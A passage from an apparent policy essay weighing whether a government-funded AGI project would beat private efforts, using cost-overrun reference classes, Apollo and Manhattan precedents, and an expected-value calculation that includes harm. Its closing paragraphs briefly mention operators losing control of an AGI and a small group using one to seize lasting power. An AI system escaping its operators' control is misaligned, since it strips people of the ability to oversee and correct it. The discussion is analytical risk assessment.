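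The direction of cause is uncertain. Managers rated the projects after they had finished, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they can't rule this out statistically, though they think the effect mostly runs the other way. The study therefore doesn't show that calling AI unique would make a national project more expensive, but it does show that a manager's feeling that a project is unique is poor evidence that it has no precedents.

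Even NASA's leaders denied that Apollo was unique. They argued that engineers already had the basic knowledge and technology to reach the Moon, and worried that seeing the programme as exceptional put it at risk.

AI systems already work, and this is a good reason to compare a national AGI project with the French reactors, which also started from a proven design, and to give less weight to Strategic Computing. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, companies would go from 1.8 million to 27 million H100 equivalents in a little over two years. This private construction makes the project's data centres look feasible, but it also makes it less clear why the state should build them.

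The strongest argument that an AGI project would differ from past projects is that AI could speed up its own research, which no past reference class can account for. But companies competing with a national project would have the same help, so it could bring AGI closer for everyone without giving the state project any advantage. It might also speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, where researchers find it harder to tell whether an answer is right.

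A forecast for a project with few precedents can start from the overruns on more familiar projects. A Swedish official did this when estimating the cost risk of closing the country's nuclear plants and storing their waste, which almost nobody had done before. He used the overruns on roads, railways and bridges as a minimum, since an unfamiliar task was unlikely to be less risky than a familiar one, and planned to revise the figure as evidence came in. A government could likewise use the overruns on buildings as a minimum for AI data centres, unless Uptime's data eventually showed that companies do better.

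### Possibility and high stakes

A government deciding whether to fund a national AGI project needs to know how much the project would improve on what companies would do anyway. The Manhattan Project can't be used to estimate that, because no company was trying to build an atomic bomb. Some advocates would say that the precedent only has to show that a state can solve a very hard technical problem quickly. It does show that, but few people now doubt that someone could build AGI.

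Levin and Maas's argument that high stakes justify taking long odds seriously is better. A $366 billion project with a 10% chance of success would break even if AGI were worth $3.7 trillion, and AGI could well be worth more. A defender can therefore accept a pessimistic reference class and still support the project.

But the 10% has to be the increase in the chance of success from the project, which could be much smaller if companies would build AGI at nearly the same time without it. The calculation also has to include harm, because stakes high enough to justify a small chance of success also make a small chance of disaster matter a great deal. Suppose the project has a 30% chance of building AGI, which would be worth $10 trillion if it went well, but one time in ten it goes badly. If a bad outcome cost $78 trillion, the expected harm would cancel the expected gain. That is less than the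 world economy produces in a year, and many of the people who worry about AI have much worse outcomes in mind.

A crash programme can do harm by meeting its technical goal. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine probably gave a few hundred of them a rare paralysing illness. Barnett and Scher worry about loss of control and war, and also that a small group could use a successful national AGI project to seize lasting power. They rate the risk of such a seizure as high under a national project and medium if companies carry on as now.

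Cost and schedule data can't measure any of these risks. If a project built AGI on time and on budget, and its operators then lost control of the AGI, a database of overruns would still list the project among the few that met both targets.
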